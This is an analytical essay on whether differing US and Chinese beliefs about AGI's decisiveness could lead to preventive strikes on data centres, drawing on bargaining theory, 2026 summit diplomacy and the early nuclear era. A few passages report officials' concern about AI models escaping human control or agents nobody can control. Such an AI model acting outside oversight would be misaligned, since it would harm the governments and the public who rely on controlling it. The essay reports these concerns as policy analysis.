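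A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. A naive Alice plays with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob reasons the same way, he agrees to play only with at least a 4, so Alice can't win with a 4 and should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can't win either, and each should consider playing only with a 6. Two sixes tie and both players lose the fee, so nobody ever plays. A government that finds its opponent willing to fight should likewise conclude that the opponent has private reasons to expect to win.

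Fey and Ramsay still find no war when leaders are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring bad news or failing to learn from silence. But their result can fail if a leader rules out something that is true. A government that was certain AGI could never be decisive would be making that mistake if it proved decisive.

Their theorem also needs three assumptions that fit a preventive attack badly: war happens only if both sides choose it, either side can always get a settlement instead, and neither side gains by surprise. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object that these assumptions let one government impose peace on another that would rather fight. To show this, they modify a bargaining game so that the contented state can always reopen talks and its opponent can't attack without its consent. War never happens in the modified game, but the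 contented state never concedes anything, however bad the peace is for its opponent.

In their own account, optimism leads to war through a gamble. One state makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer would satisfy either, while a mean one would save a good deal if the opponent is weak but lead to war if it is strong. War breaks out when the first state is confident enough to make the mean offer and the opponent is strong enough to refuse it. (Fey and Ramsay reply that the refusal would end the first state's optimism before any fighting. Slantchev and Tarar show that, with three or more possible levels of strength, it could remain too optimistic to make the generous offer.)

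The same gamble could occur over AGI. Suppose Washington doubts that AGI is decisive but knows that Beijing may be convinced it is. A convinced Beijing would attack unless Washington offered limits on American AI, while an unconvinced Beijing would not attack at all. Washington would lose 3 from the limits and 5 from an attack, so it does better to offer the limits only if it thinks Beijing is more than 60% likely to be convinced. At 40%, it offers nothing and accepts a 40% chance of being attacked, because an expected loss of 2 is better than a certain loss of 3. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that a sceptical government can understand what its rival may fear and still run the risk.

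Slantchev and Tarar have the stronger argument about preventive attack, because a government about to lose its data centres can't stop the missiles by asking for talks. Fey and Ramsay would not necessarily disagree, since they accept that war can occur in models where one side can start it alone, and they still consider commitment problems a viable explanation. They also suggest that Germany in 1914 is better understood as fearing a stronger Russia than as expecting an easy victory.

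### Which prior fits a machine nobody has built?

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Smith and Stam drop the assumption of a common prior. Their model has two nations that bargain while fighting and start with different beliefs about which would eventually win. Fey and Ramsay, in *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005), accept that such models are mathematically consistent but reject Smith and Stam's reasons for using them. Smith and Stam (2006) defend dropping the assumption and treat differing beliefs as a basic cause of war in their model.

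The two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that any game with differing priors has an equivalent in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly, and vice versa. They call the choice largely a matter of taste, but they prefer the common prior because differing priors leave the origin of the disagreement unexplained.

For AGI, the answer depends on which belief the two governments disagree about. Beliefs about progress fit the common prior assumption fairly well, because a laboratory knows its own test results and its rival does not, so a good spy could remove much of the disagreement.

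For beliefs about the stakes, differing priors are the better assumption. Two armies that disagree about tanks can study past battles, but nobody has a record of what happens when one state gets AGI first. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A reader who had investigated the question put the chance below 10%. Neither seems to have secret information. They disagree about how much weight to give arguments about hacking, drones and nuclear submarines, and governments with the same reports could disagree just as widely.

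Whether the disagreement comes from private information or differing priors affects how a government should respond when it discovers that its rival is alarmed. Suppose Washington learns that Beijing is preparing to sabotage American laboratories. If the disagreement comes from private information, Beijing may have learned something about AGI, and Washington should become more alarmed about the technology. If it comes from differing priors, Washington has learned only that Beijing is frightened, so it can go on thinking AGI is overrated, but it should now worry about an attack.

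New evidence should eventually bring differing beliefs together, although it can drive them apart first. In this example, one leadership starts with a 60% probability that AGI is decisive and the other with 2%. Both then see a series of independent demonstrations, each five times as likely if AGI is decisive as if it is not.

| Demonstrations seen | Convinced leadership | Sceptical leadership |
|---|---|---|
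| None | 60% | 2% |
| One | 88% | 9% |
| Two | 97% | 34% |
| Three | 99% | 72% |

The gap between the two governments' beliefs grows from 58 points to 79 after the first demonstration, even though both saw the same thing and reasoned correctly. If both are sure that the rival will get AGI, the first leadership passes the 69% attack threshold of the two-period case immediately, while the second, more sceptical leadership passes it only after all three demonstrations. Until then, the sceptical leadership faces a rival with a reason to attack, and may assume that the rival found the evidence as unimpressive as it did.

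Differing priors give modellers a dangerous amount of freedom, because they can make almost any pair of governments fight by choosing the right priors. Fey and Ramsay's complaint that the origins of differing priors go unexplained therefore has some merit. The remedy is to take the priors from evidence about the actual leaderships, and to try a range of them where the evidence is thin.

### Fearing a rival's fear

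Leaders who think AGI is mostly hype still have something to fear if they suspect their rival believes in it. The four-case table leaves out what each side thinks the other believes.

Thomas Schelling described how such beliefs can reinforce each other, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) summarises his 1960 model, in which either side might attack by mistake after a false alarm. Each side knows this about the other and so becomes readier to attack, and each knows that the other has become readier too, so a small chance of error can grow into a large chance of war.

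Baliga and Sjöström replace the false alarm with uncertainty about motives. Two governments decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly every possible leader would prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if sure the other was arming. A few would arm regardless. Neither government knows which kind of leader the other has.

Suppose that 2% of possible leaders always arm. Another 3% are nervous enough to arm if they see a 2% chance that the other side will. The chance is now 5%, which leads another 7% to arm, and the resulting 12% chance leads still more to arm. If nervousness varies widely and without gaps, this continues until every leader arms, although 98% would have preferred mutual restraint. But if nobody beyond the original 2% would arm on less than a 10% chance, arming need not spread.

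If the 2% chance is of a rival convinced about AGI rather than an aggressive leader, two sceptical governments could still prepare for a conflict over a technology that neither considers decisive. They probably wouldn't start by bombing each other's data centres. Reciprocal fear leads to attack when striking first protects the attacker, and destroying a rival's data centre does nothing to stop the missiles or hackers aimed at one's own, unless the rival's AI is running the attack. A frightened sceptic has more reason to disperse its computers, harden its networks and plant malware for use in retaliation.

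A sceptical Washington might move its laboratories underground, but a government that expected to build something decisive in them would do much the same. Beijing could therefore see the move and conclude that Washington expected this. An analyst who watched only behaviour could make the same mistake and record a belief that Washington doesn't hold.

Talking can help even though lying carries no penalty and every leader has a reason to claim to be peaceful, since each wants the other side to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which such talk is informative. Moderately tough leaders, who most want to match whatever the rival does, say they are hawks. This makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the doubt about what it will do. Peaceful leaders and the most aggressive ones both claim to be doves. If the most aggressive leaders are rare enough, talking can cut the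 chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

Because the most aggressive leader also claims to be a dove, some reassurances will be false. In 1935 Britain accepted Hitler's assurance that Germany would limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, in a treaty he did not intend to respect. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that talk doesn't solve the problem if the cause is faulty warning, and that their results on communication don't apply to starting a war when the advantage of striking first is large. Talks could calm two leaders who are sceptical of AGI but suspicious of each other. Assurances would not be enough if Beijing so feared what American AGI would make possible that it would attack regardless of American intentions.

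### How one side's doubts can keep the peace

If one government is sceptical about AGI, there is one fewer potential attacker. A rival that knows about these doubts has less reason to fear an attack and can relax its own preparations. The reader who disagreed with Delaney expects many governments to be sceptical and to see no reason to strike a rival over its superintelligence. Another reader thinks superintelligence will look mostly like a harmless commercial product, in which case other governments would react as they did to the spread of computers in armed forces rather than to the invention of nuclear weapons.

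A government can also believe AGI is enormously important and still be content to come second. That would be Beijing's position if it became what Mueller calls a "fast follower", copying American research instead of sabotaging it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private laboratory.

Beijing's patience as the follower depends on being able to copy American models quickly enough. If the United States stopped its models from leaking, sabotage would become harder, but Beijing would also lose one reason not to attempt it. Beijing could lose that reason without any American action if it found that stolen models were useless without the people who built them. It could then go from waiting to alarm very late in the race, with little time left for anything except an attack.

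Espionage can frighten the leading country as well. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to corrupt it, and the victim cannot easily tell which the intruder intended. If Washington believes AGI is decisive and values its lead highly, a successful theft gives it the motive to attack shown in the second row of the table, because the theft lets Beijing catch up.

Disagreement about AGI can even make a bargain easier, just as two people who disagree about the odds can both expect to gain from a bet. If Washington regarded AGI as an ordinary product, it would think it was giving up less by capping the largest training runs than if it expected to rule the world with them. If Beijing were convinced of AGI's power, it would make large concessions in trade or territory to get that cap, and both governments could think they had the better of the deal.

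An agreement on a cap faces two obstacles. Beijing would have to persuade Washington that its alarm was real, which is hard because any state would like to slow its rival down and could pretend to be frightened. Washington's promise would also be reliable only while it remained sceptical about AGI. If it later came to share Beijing's view, it would believe it was giving up a great deal by accepting the cap, and would have strong reason to break the agreement.

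### How the same doubts can bring on an attack

A government that doesn't expect AGI to be decisive won't know which of its actions look threatening to a rival that does. It may announce an enormous data centre as good news for jobs, put it next to two others because electricity is cheap there, and leave all three poorly defended. It has no reason to hide the programme and sees no point in negotiating about it. When the rival protests, officials may mistake the complaint for a tactic in a trade dispute.

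An open AGI programme can be harmless or even useful, because it lets a rival see when progress is slow. But a concentrated, unprotected programme makes a frightened rival think that a few strikes would be enough to stop it.

Scepticism in government doesn't necessarily slow AGI development. American companies could build AGI for profit while officials in Washington dismissed the idea, and leaders in Beijing who took AGI seriously would still see it nearing completion. Official assurances that the work was purely commercial would count for little, since Mueller expects foreign audiences to judge by actions when actions and words conflict, and to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions.

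Whether a disagreement about AGI is calming or dangerous depends first on which government has doubts. If it is the one behind, the disagreement is calming as long as that government stays behind, because it won't attack and gives the one ahead little reason to. If the government ahead has the doubts, its more frightened rival has a motive to attack, and it has made no preparations.

When a sceptical government is ahead, the most useful evidence shows whether it knows how its rival sees its programme. One sign is whether its military exercises include an attack on AI sites. Another is whether it answers protests about a particular facility with an explanation or an offer, or passes them to the trade ministry. An analyst could also watch how a suspected fast follower reacts to losing access to the leader's work. Spending more on adoption and its own research would suggest that it can still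 tolerate second place, while looking for ways to disable the leader's facilities would suggest that it can't.

An estimate of war risk needs to account for what each government thinks the other believes about AGI, as well as how far apart their beliefs are. Suppose Beijing gives a 90% chance to AGI being decisive and Washington gives 5%. If Washington knows Beijing's figure, it can protect its laboratories, explain what they are doing and offer limits that require little sacrifice. If it thinks Beijing's figure is also about 5%, it will do none of this. An analyst who recorded only the two probabilities could not tell these situations apart.

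## What do the two leaderships appear to believe about AGI?

Neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping has put a public figure on the chance that AGI would give one country a decisive advantage. An analyst has to infer their beliefs from speeches, plans, trade rules and the accounts of people who have worked in government. There was plenty of this material by December 2026, after three summits between the two men in one year and the start of formal AI talks. But most of it concerns AI in general, and very little bears on whether either government expects AGI to change the balance of power.

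### What different kinds of evidence are worth

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and summit statements | What a leader wants others to think | A believer and a salesman may use the same words |
| Budgets and national plans | What a government will give up other things for | Spending on AI can pay off even if AGI never arrives |
| Procurement and export controls | How much officials value particular equipment | Trade bargaining and industrial policy can explain the same rules |
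| Intelligence assessments | What advisers have told a leader about the rival | Most are secret, and leaders may ignore them |
| Interviews | Doubts and reasons that speeches leave out | The people willing to talk have often left office |

Public statements are weak evidence of what a leader believes about AGI, because leaders with different beliefs may say the same thing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a leader believes AGI would be decisive, and then hears the leader declare that the country must win the AI race. A leader with that belief might say this 90% of the time, but one who saw AI only as a valuable industry might still say it 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the analyst's estimate should then rise only to about 36%.

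An expensive action is more informative. If a believer had a 40% chance of cutting other weapons programmes to pay for an AGI project, and a sceptic only a 10% chance, seeing it happen should take the analyst from 30% to 63%. (All these numbers are hypothetical.)

The analyst also has to decide whose beliefs count. A president or party leader would order an attack, and advisers matter insofar as they influence that person. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Commission only advises, so its recommendation is evidence of what its members believed. If Congress and the president had funded a programme on that scale, it would be strong evidence of what they believed.

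Laboratories and legislators are further from the decision whether to bomb a data centre. Anthropic writes that AI is entering a period of great acceleration and that a shortage of computing power keeps Chinese laboratories from catching up. Leaders may well hear this view, but Anthropic competes with those laboratories. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who helped write the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying that superintelligence was arriving. Wang would have no say in the decision, and neither would Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she shared the essay and called for a ban on superintelligence.

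An event's location can also mislead readers about what leaders believe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum about AGI and national security held in the US Capitol in September 2025. The subject had certainly reached Congress by then, but people can attend a discussion of AGI without believing in it.

### Washington: winning, selling and stabilising

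Trump talks about AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. He has also said that a smart president is enough to rein in AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to VOA, he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and anything else that might stifle it. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it.

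The slogan about winning doesn't establish that Trump is nearly certain about the stakes, although it would mean that if taken literally. It refers to AI rather than AGI and doesn't specify what the winner gets. A president could use it whether he expected AI to dominate the world's markets or to disarm China, and Trump's dislike of regulation fits both beliefs.

His administration's vocabulary is even less informative. The administration calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but VOA, a broadcaster that the US government funds, tells its readers that SI is what people commonly call AI. The term presumably covers even ordinary chatbots, so its use doesn't show that Washington expects machines far beyond human ability.

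The same caution applies to two initiatives with "Super Intelligence" in their names. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. In October, according to Gizmodo, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter, but it doesn't show which security concern the White House has in mind. A voluntary accord is also a mild response for someone who believes the companies are building a technology that will decide the fate of nations.

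#### What the chip rules suggest

Export controls should be better evidence of leaders' beliefs than slogans are, because they cost American companies money and annoy Beijing. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, to keep Chinese firms from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States.

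In the same week, though, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The remark is consistent with at least three beliefs, which have very different implications for war. He may think of chips as ordinary exports that lose their value with age. He may think the race will be over by then, so later sales won't matter. Or he may think the American lead is permanent, so selling older chips is harmless.

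HeadTopics also reports disagreement inside the administration about how hard to press Beijing, and that Trump delayed tougher limits because he didn't want to insult China just before his visit. A rule made amid such a dispute reflects several people's beliefs as well as the timing of the summit.

#### How far behind Washington thinks China is

American officials have been clearer about AI progress than about what is at stake. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, as saying of China's efforts to build its own chips and related technology that "they are probably many years behind". If computing power determines how fast AI advances, someone who believes this has little reason to expect China to build AGI first.

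The research group Epoch AI, however, estimates that the United States leads in frontier models by months. Officials who judge progress by chips could therefore hold very different beliefs from those who judge it by models, and both could cite facts in support.

Bessent has also argued that American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, such as cyberattacks. These threats are a reason to keep a lead, but countering them doesn't require a decisive one.

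#### The Pentagon's public line

Elbridge Colby, the under-secretary of defence for policy, said on 1 December 2026 that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it or change its regime. He still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two countries' armed forces had held talks in November on preventing crises and unsafe encounters.

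Colby's remarks are about what the United States would do with its power, not how much power AGI would bring. They could calm Beijing, but they face the commitment problem, because no Chinese leader could count on Colby or his successor to repeat them if AGI shifted the balance of power in America's favour.

### What security leaders told OpenAI

The best public account of what American security leaders think about AI is *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI. Senior national security experts and leaders described for it how they see AI and how hard it is to get institutions to adapt. None of them was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course.

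Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought that officials had enough information but also had a "visceral belief gap". On this view, using the technology might convince a leader, but one more report would not.

Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, raised a different kind of doubt. He said that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it, and compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. A leader who agreed with Danzig could think AGI astonishing and still expect power to shift slowly enough for concessions to keep up.

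OpenAI had an interest in these interviews, and its researchers chose the quotations. Several interviewees wanted government and technology companies to work more closely together, which would suit OpenAI. Danzig and Shanahan are also out of office. Still, Pruet and colleagues report that interviewees said national leaders were hard to persuade, and that understanding of AI varied among civilian and military leaders. If so, an analyst should not attribute a single belief to the whole American leadership.

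Shanahan's remark also suggests that these beliefs may be unstable. Two leaders could both put the chance that AGI will be decisive at 40%, one after years of study and the other because half the advisers fear AGI and half laugh at it. The second leader's estimate could jump to 80% after one impressive demonstration. A model that includes only the 40% estimates would leave out this difference.

The laboratories themselves can give leaders the frightening half of the advice. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and America's newest missile submarines could be obsolete before the last of them deployed. This is an illustration, and they avoid predicting dates. A leader who heard it without that qualification might conclude that nuclear deterrence had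 about a decade left, which Fearon thinks very unlikely.

### A proposal to plan for strikes

The most direct American discussion of attacking Chinese AGI comes from outside government. Jacob Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommends that policymakers run a scenario exercise on halting Chinese work towards AGI, including when and how the United States might intervene.

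He wants officials to consider options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. He has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough. Planners would have to identify the right buildings, choose the weapons and weigh the risk of a general war. He also wants agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such an attack, which implies he doesn't think they know yet.

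William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centres because of how China might use them would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection is strong against strikes but weaker against an exercise, since officials who had worked through the consequences in advance might be less likely to order a strike in a panic. However, an exercise can also make a strike look like a normal option.

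Stokes doesn't seem convinced that AGI would be decisive. He argues that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and that this might not work. He also recommends discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. Governments plan for many events they consider unlikely, so even an official version of his exercise would be poor evidence that leaders expected China to develop AGI first or meant to attack.

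Other governments may not read Stokes so carefully. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, with a machine-written summary. The summary describes his work as "suggesting military strikes" and leaves out the scenario exercise and the doubts about AGI's power. A Chinese official who saw only the summary could mistake one analyst's contingency planning for a sign of what Washington intends. The official would then be wrong about American beliefs, even if nobody in the White House had read Stokes.

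### Beijing: adoption first, and perhaps AGI later

Xi's public remarks about AI concern safety and control. When he met Trump on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). A few days earlier, asked by a journalist about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's foreign ministry replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

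Statements like these are weak evidence of what leaders believe about AGI. A government behind in chips benefits from openness whatever it believes about the technology's future. A leader might call for human control because they fear superintelligence, or because they want chatbots to obey the censors.

China's plans are more informative because officials have to meet the targets in them. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to raise the use of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are adoption targets, and a factory can help meet them without helping to develop AGI.

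Specialists disagree about how much to conclude from this emphasis. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that frontier capability will turn into an unassailable strategic advantage, and China as betting that adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems will matter more. If that describes the beliefs of China's leaders, they think AGI is unlikely to be decisive.

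Stokes sees less unity in China's approach, which he concludes is a messy, still-developing mixture of the four interpretations he considers. In his view, AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but it doesn't guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Both assessments leave open a change of policy, which a war-risk estimate for the next ten years needs to allow for.

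All these readings also face the difficulty that a leader who believed in AGI but couldn't get enough advanced chips to compete for it would emphasise adoption, just as a leader who doubted AGI would. Adoption would make sensible use of the available hardware and build an industry that could later support a larger effort. An adoption plan is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Xi doubts AGI is decisive.

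China's chip purchases are similarly ambiguous. Bessent says that Chinese firms have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can obtain under licence, because they are trying to build their own. A government that expected AGI within three years would surely want every good chip it could get. But if it expected AGI in ten years, and expected Washington to cut off supplies before then, it might accept worse chips now to become self-sufficient. The low orders are therefore evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AGI soon, but rather weaker evidence that it doesn't expect AGI at all.

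China's military use of AI suggests an interest narrower than AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That speed would be an advantage in a war over Taiwan, and systems well short of AGI could provide it.

### One dialogue under two names

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes that round as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent and He already had a working relationship, and using it was probably the quickest way to begin. Sending them rather than generals may therefore be only weak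 evidence that the two governments did not think they were bargaining over their survival.

At the White House later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

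Chinese accounts use a plainer name for the talks. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) calls them the China–US artificial intelligence dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology.

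The simplest explanation is that Trump likes his term and Beijing prefers the ordinary one. In that case, the names are not evidence of either side's view of AGI. Beijing may also have avoided the American name because it did not want to endorse the idea that superintelligence is near, or that it is what is at stake. A Chinese official who took the American name literally could even conclude that Washington expected to have superintelligence soon, which would be an alarming mistake if the name were only a marketing preference.

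After their November meeting, Trump said the two leaders had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). One could therefore have meant a machine that outthinks humanity while the other meant better industrial software.

The White House's announcement of the incident channel was equally vague. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. Chinese preparations for the next round began with these gaps. In Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, the first task is to agree on what counts as a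 major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. The next is to set what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

The White House had promised another exchange by November. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both governments confirmed the date as November 27. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day.

Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi's reported remark about human control is broader and doesn't mention the armed forces. Using the understanding as evidence of Xi's beliefs about military AI therefore means relying on an American minister's summary of it.

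### Did 2026 change official minds?

The clearest change during the year was that both governments paid more attention to AI escaping control. Bessent said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Yuyuan Tantian described what the two countries would need to do if a model ran out of control or escaped. Officials or commentators on both sides now raise these concrete worries in similar terms.

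Trump's position also shifted slightly. In September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By 19 November he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails". He may have become more worried, or he may simply have wanted something to announce at a summit that also dealt with tariffs and farm exports.

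There is much less evidence that either government changed its mind about whether AGI would be decisive. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, while continuing to compete. Officials talk this way about a dangerous technology that both countries will have. A government that expected whichever country reached AGI first to dominate the other would be unlikely to want to share its testing methods, unless it thought an accident was the more urgent danger.

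Fear of an accident gives both governments a reason to exchange warnings, while fear of a rival's decisive advantage gives the government that is behind a reason to attack. But a leader who thinks the rival is about to lose control of a dangerous system may also want to sabotage the project, even without believing that the rival would gain anything from it. More attention to safety in both capitals would therefore probably reduce the risk of war, but this isn't certain.

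It's also hard to tell whether events changed officials' beliefs or only what they were prepared to say. An adviser may have worried about runaway agents for years but found it acceptable to mention them only in 2026. The adviser's statements would then have changed suddenly with little change in belief.

### Will leaders recognise the stakes in time?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on governments seeing superintelligence as a threat before someone builds it. According to IAPS's summary of their argument, MAIM's proponents expect great powers to see it that way in time, but Rendall and colleagues doubt they will.

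The record of 2026 supports neither side fully. "Superintelligence" has become an official term in Washington, heads of government discuss it at summits, and their representatives prepare for machines that escape control. Sceptics who predicted that leaders would refuse to discuss the subject were wrong. But leaders can discuss AI's dangers without believing that a rival's AGI would leave their country helpless, which is the belief MAIM depends on. The public evidence that either leadership holds that belief is thin.

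Part of the dispute may arise because the two sides have different people in mind. The security leaders who spoke to OpenAI took AI's effects on the balance of power seriously, and some described trouble persuading their superiors. Intelligence and defence officials may thus recognise the stakes years before a president does. In that case, MAIM's proponents would be right about officials, and Rendall and colleagues would be right about presidents. The president's view is the one that matters for bombing. A covert operation against a laboratory's network might require convincing fewer people, so recognition within the security services could be enough for sabotage but far from enough for war.

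The opposite could happen in China. If Xi became convinced, he could redirect ministries and state funds much faster than an American president could win over Congress, the companies and the courts. Outsiders would also find it harder to see the change coming, because they have nothing like the OpenAI interviews for Beijing. Stokes's "not yet" could be out of date for several months before anyone in Washington noticed.

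### The range of beliefs that the evidence allows

The table gives rough ranges for the beliefs of the two top leaderships at the end of 2026. Nobody has measured these beliefs, so the ranges are judgements from the evidence above, and another analyst could reasonably move most of the limits by ten points.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever has it first | 10–60% | 5–50% |
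| The rival would reach AGI first, if either country does | 5–30% | 50–90% |
| What each thinks the other gives to AGI being decisive | 5–40% | 20–80% |

The upper limit for Washington's belief about the stakes is based on taking Trump's slogan fairly seriously, and on the chip controls and JPMorganChase's account of the American bet. The lower limit is based on Trump's openness to selling Blackwell chips, officials' loose use of "super intelligence", and Shanahan's picture of decision-makers who hear contradictory advice. It would be surprising if Trump were as confident as the most enthusiastic labs, or if he gave the idea no credence at all.

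Beijing's range starts lower because its plans emphasise adoption and its firms seem in no hurry to buy American chips. It extends to 50% because AGI has been rising among its priorities, and because a government that is behind would have good reason to hide its alarm. Almost no public evidence favours one figure within this range over another.

The beliefs about progress are easier to estimate. Trump and Bessent talk as if the United States were comfortably ahead, and Beijing knows how short of advanced chips it is. Washington's range still reaches 30% because the gap between models is much smaller than the gap between chips, and because Stokes takes the possibility of a surprise Chinese breakthrough seriously enough to plan for it. Beijing's range goes down to 50% for similar reasons, since Chinese leaders may know of progress that outsiders don't.

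The last row of the table is the most speculative and may be the most important. American officials who read about China's adoption targets could easily conclude that Beijing doesn't care much about AGI. Chinese officials hear that whoever wins AI wins, watch Washington tighten the chip rules days before a summit, and can read a headline about bombing their data centres. They may well think Washington is more convinced of AGI's importance than it is. Colby denied that the United States was trying to strangle China, so he evidently knows that some in Beijing fear it. He said he thought the Chinese understood that it wasn't, but his government would need to find out whether they do.

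## What do past cases and wargames show about acting on such beliefs?

Governments have had to decide several times whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme. Many of the American records are now open, so historians can compare what leaders believed with what turned out to be true. Nobody can do this for AGI yet. Researchers instead run exercises in which officials and analysts respond to an imaginary AI crisis.

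### A lead that would not last

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any other country's capacity to make them unless that country was a firm ally. But he also expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build one, so there seemed to be no hurry. In July 1949, CIA analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, and a CIA paper written three weeks later still gave mid-1953 as the date.

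Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), describes how American officials reacted when they saw that their nuclear lead would shrink. He finds that interest in preventive war extended well beyond a fringe of generals. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly urged Americans to become "aggressors for peace", and the Truman administration disowned the speech. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large thermonuclear force.

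The officials who worried about the balance of power were broadly right. NSC-68, a major policy review of April 1950, forecast 200 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1954, and historians now think there were about 150. Soviet forces could devastate American cities within about a decade of the first Soviet test. The two-period case implies that leaders this sure of a large fall in power should have attacked, if they had also thought that war would do their country little harm and achieve its aims.

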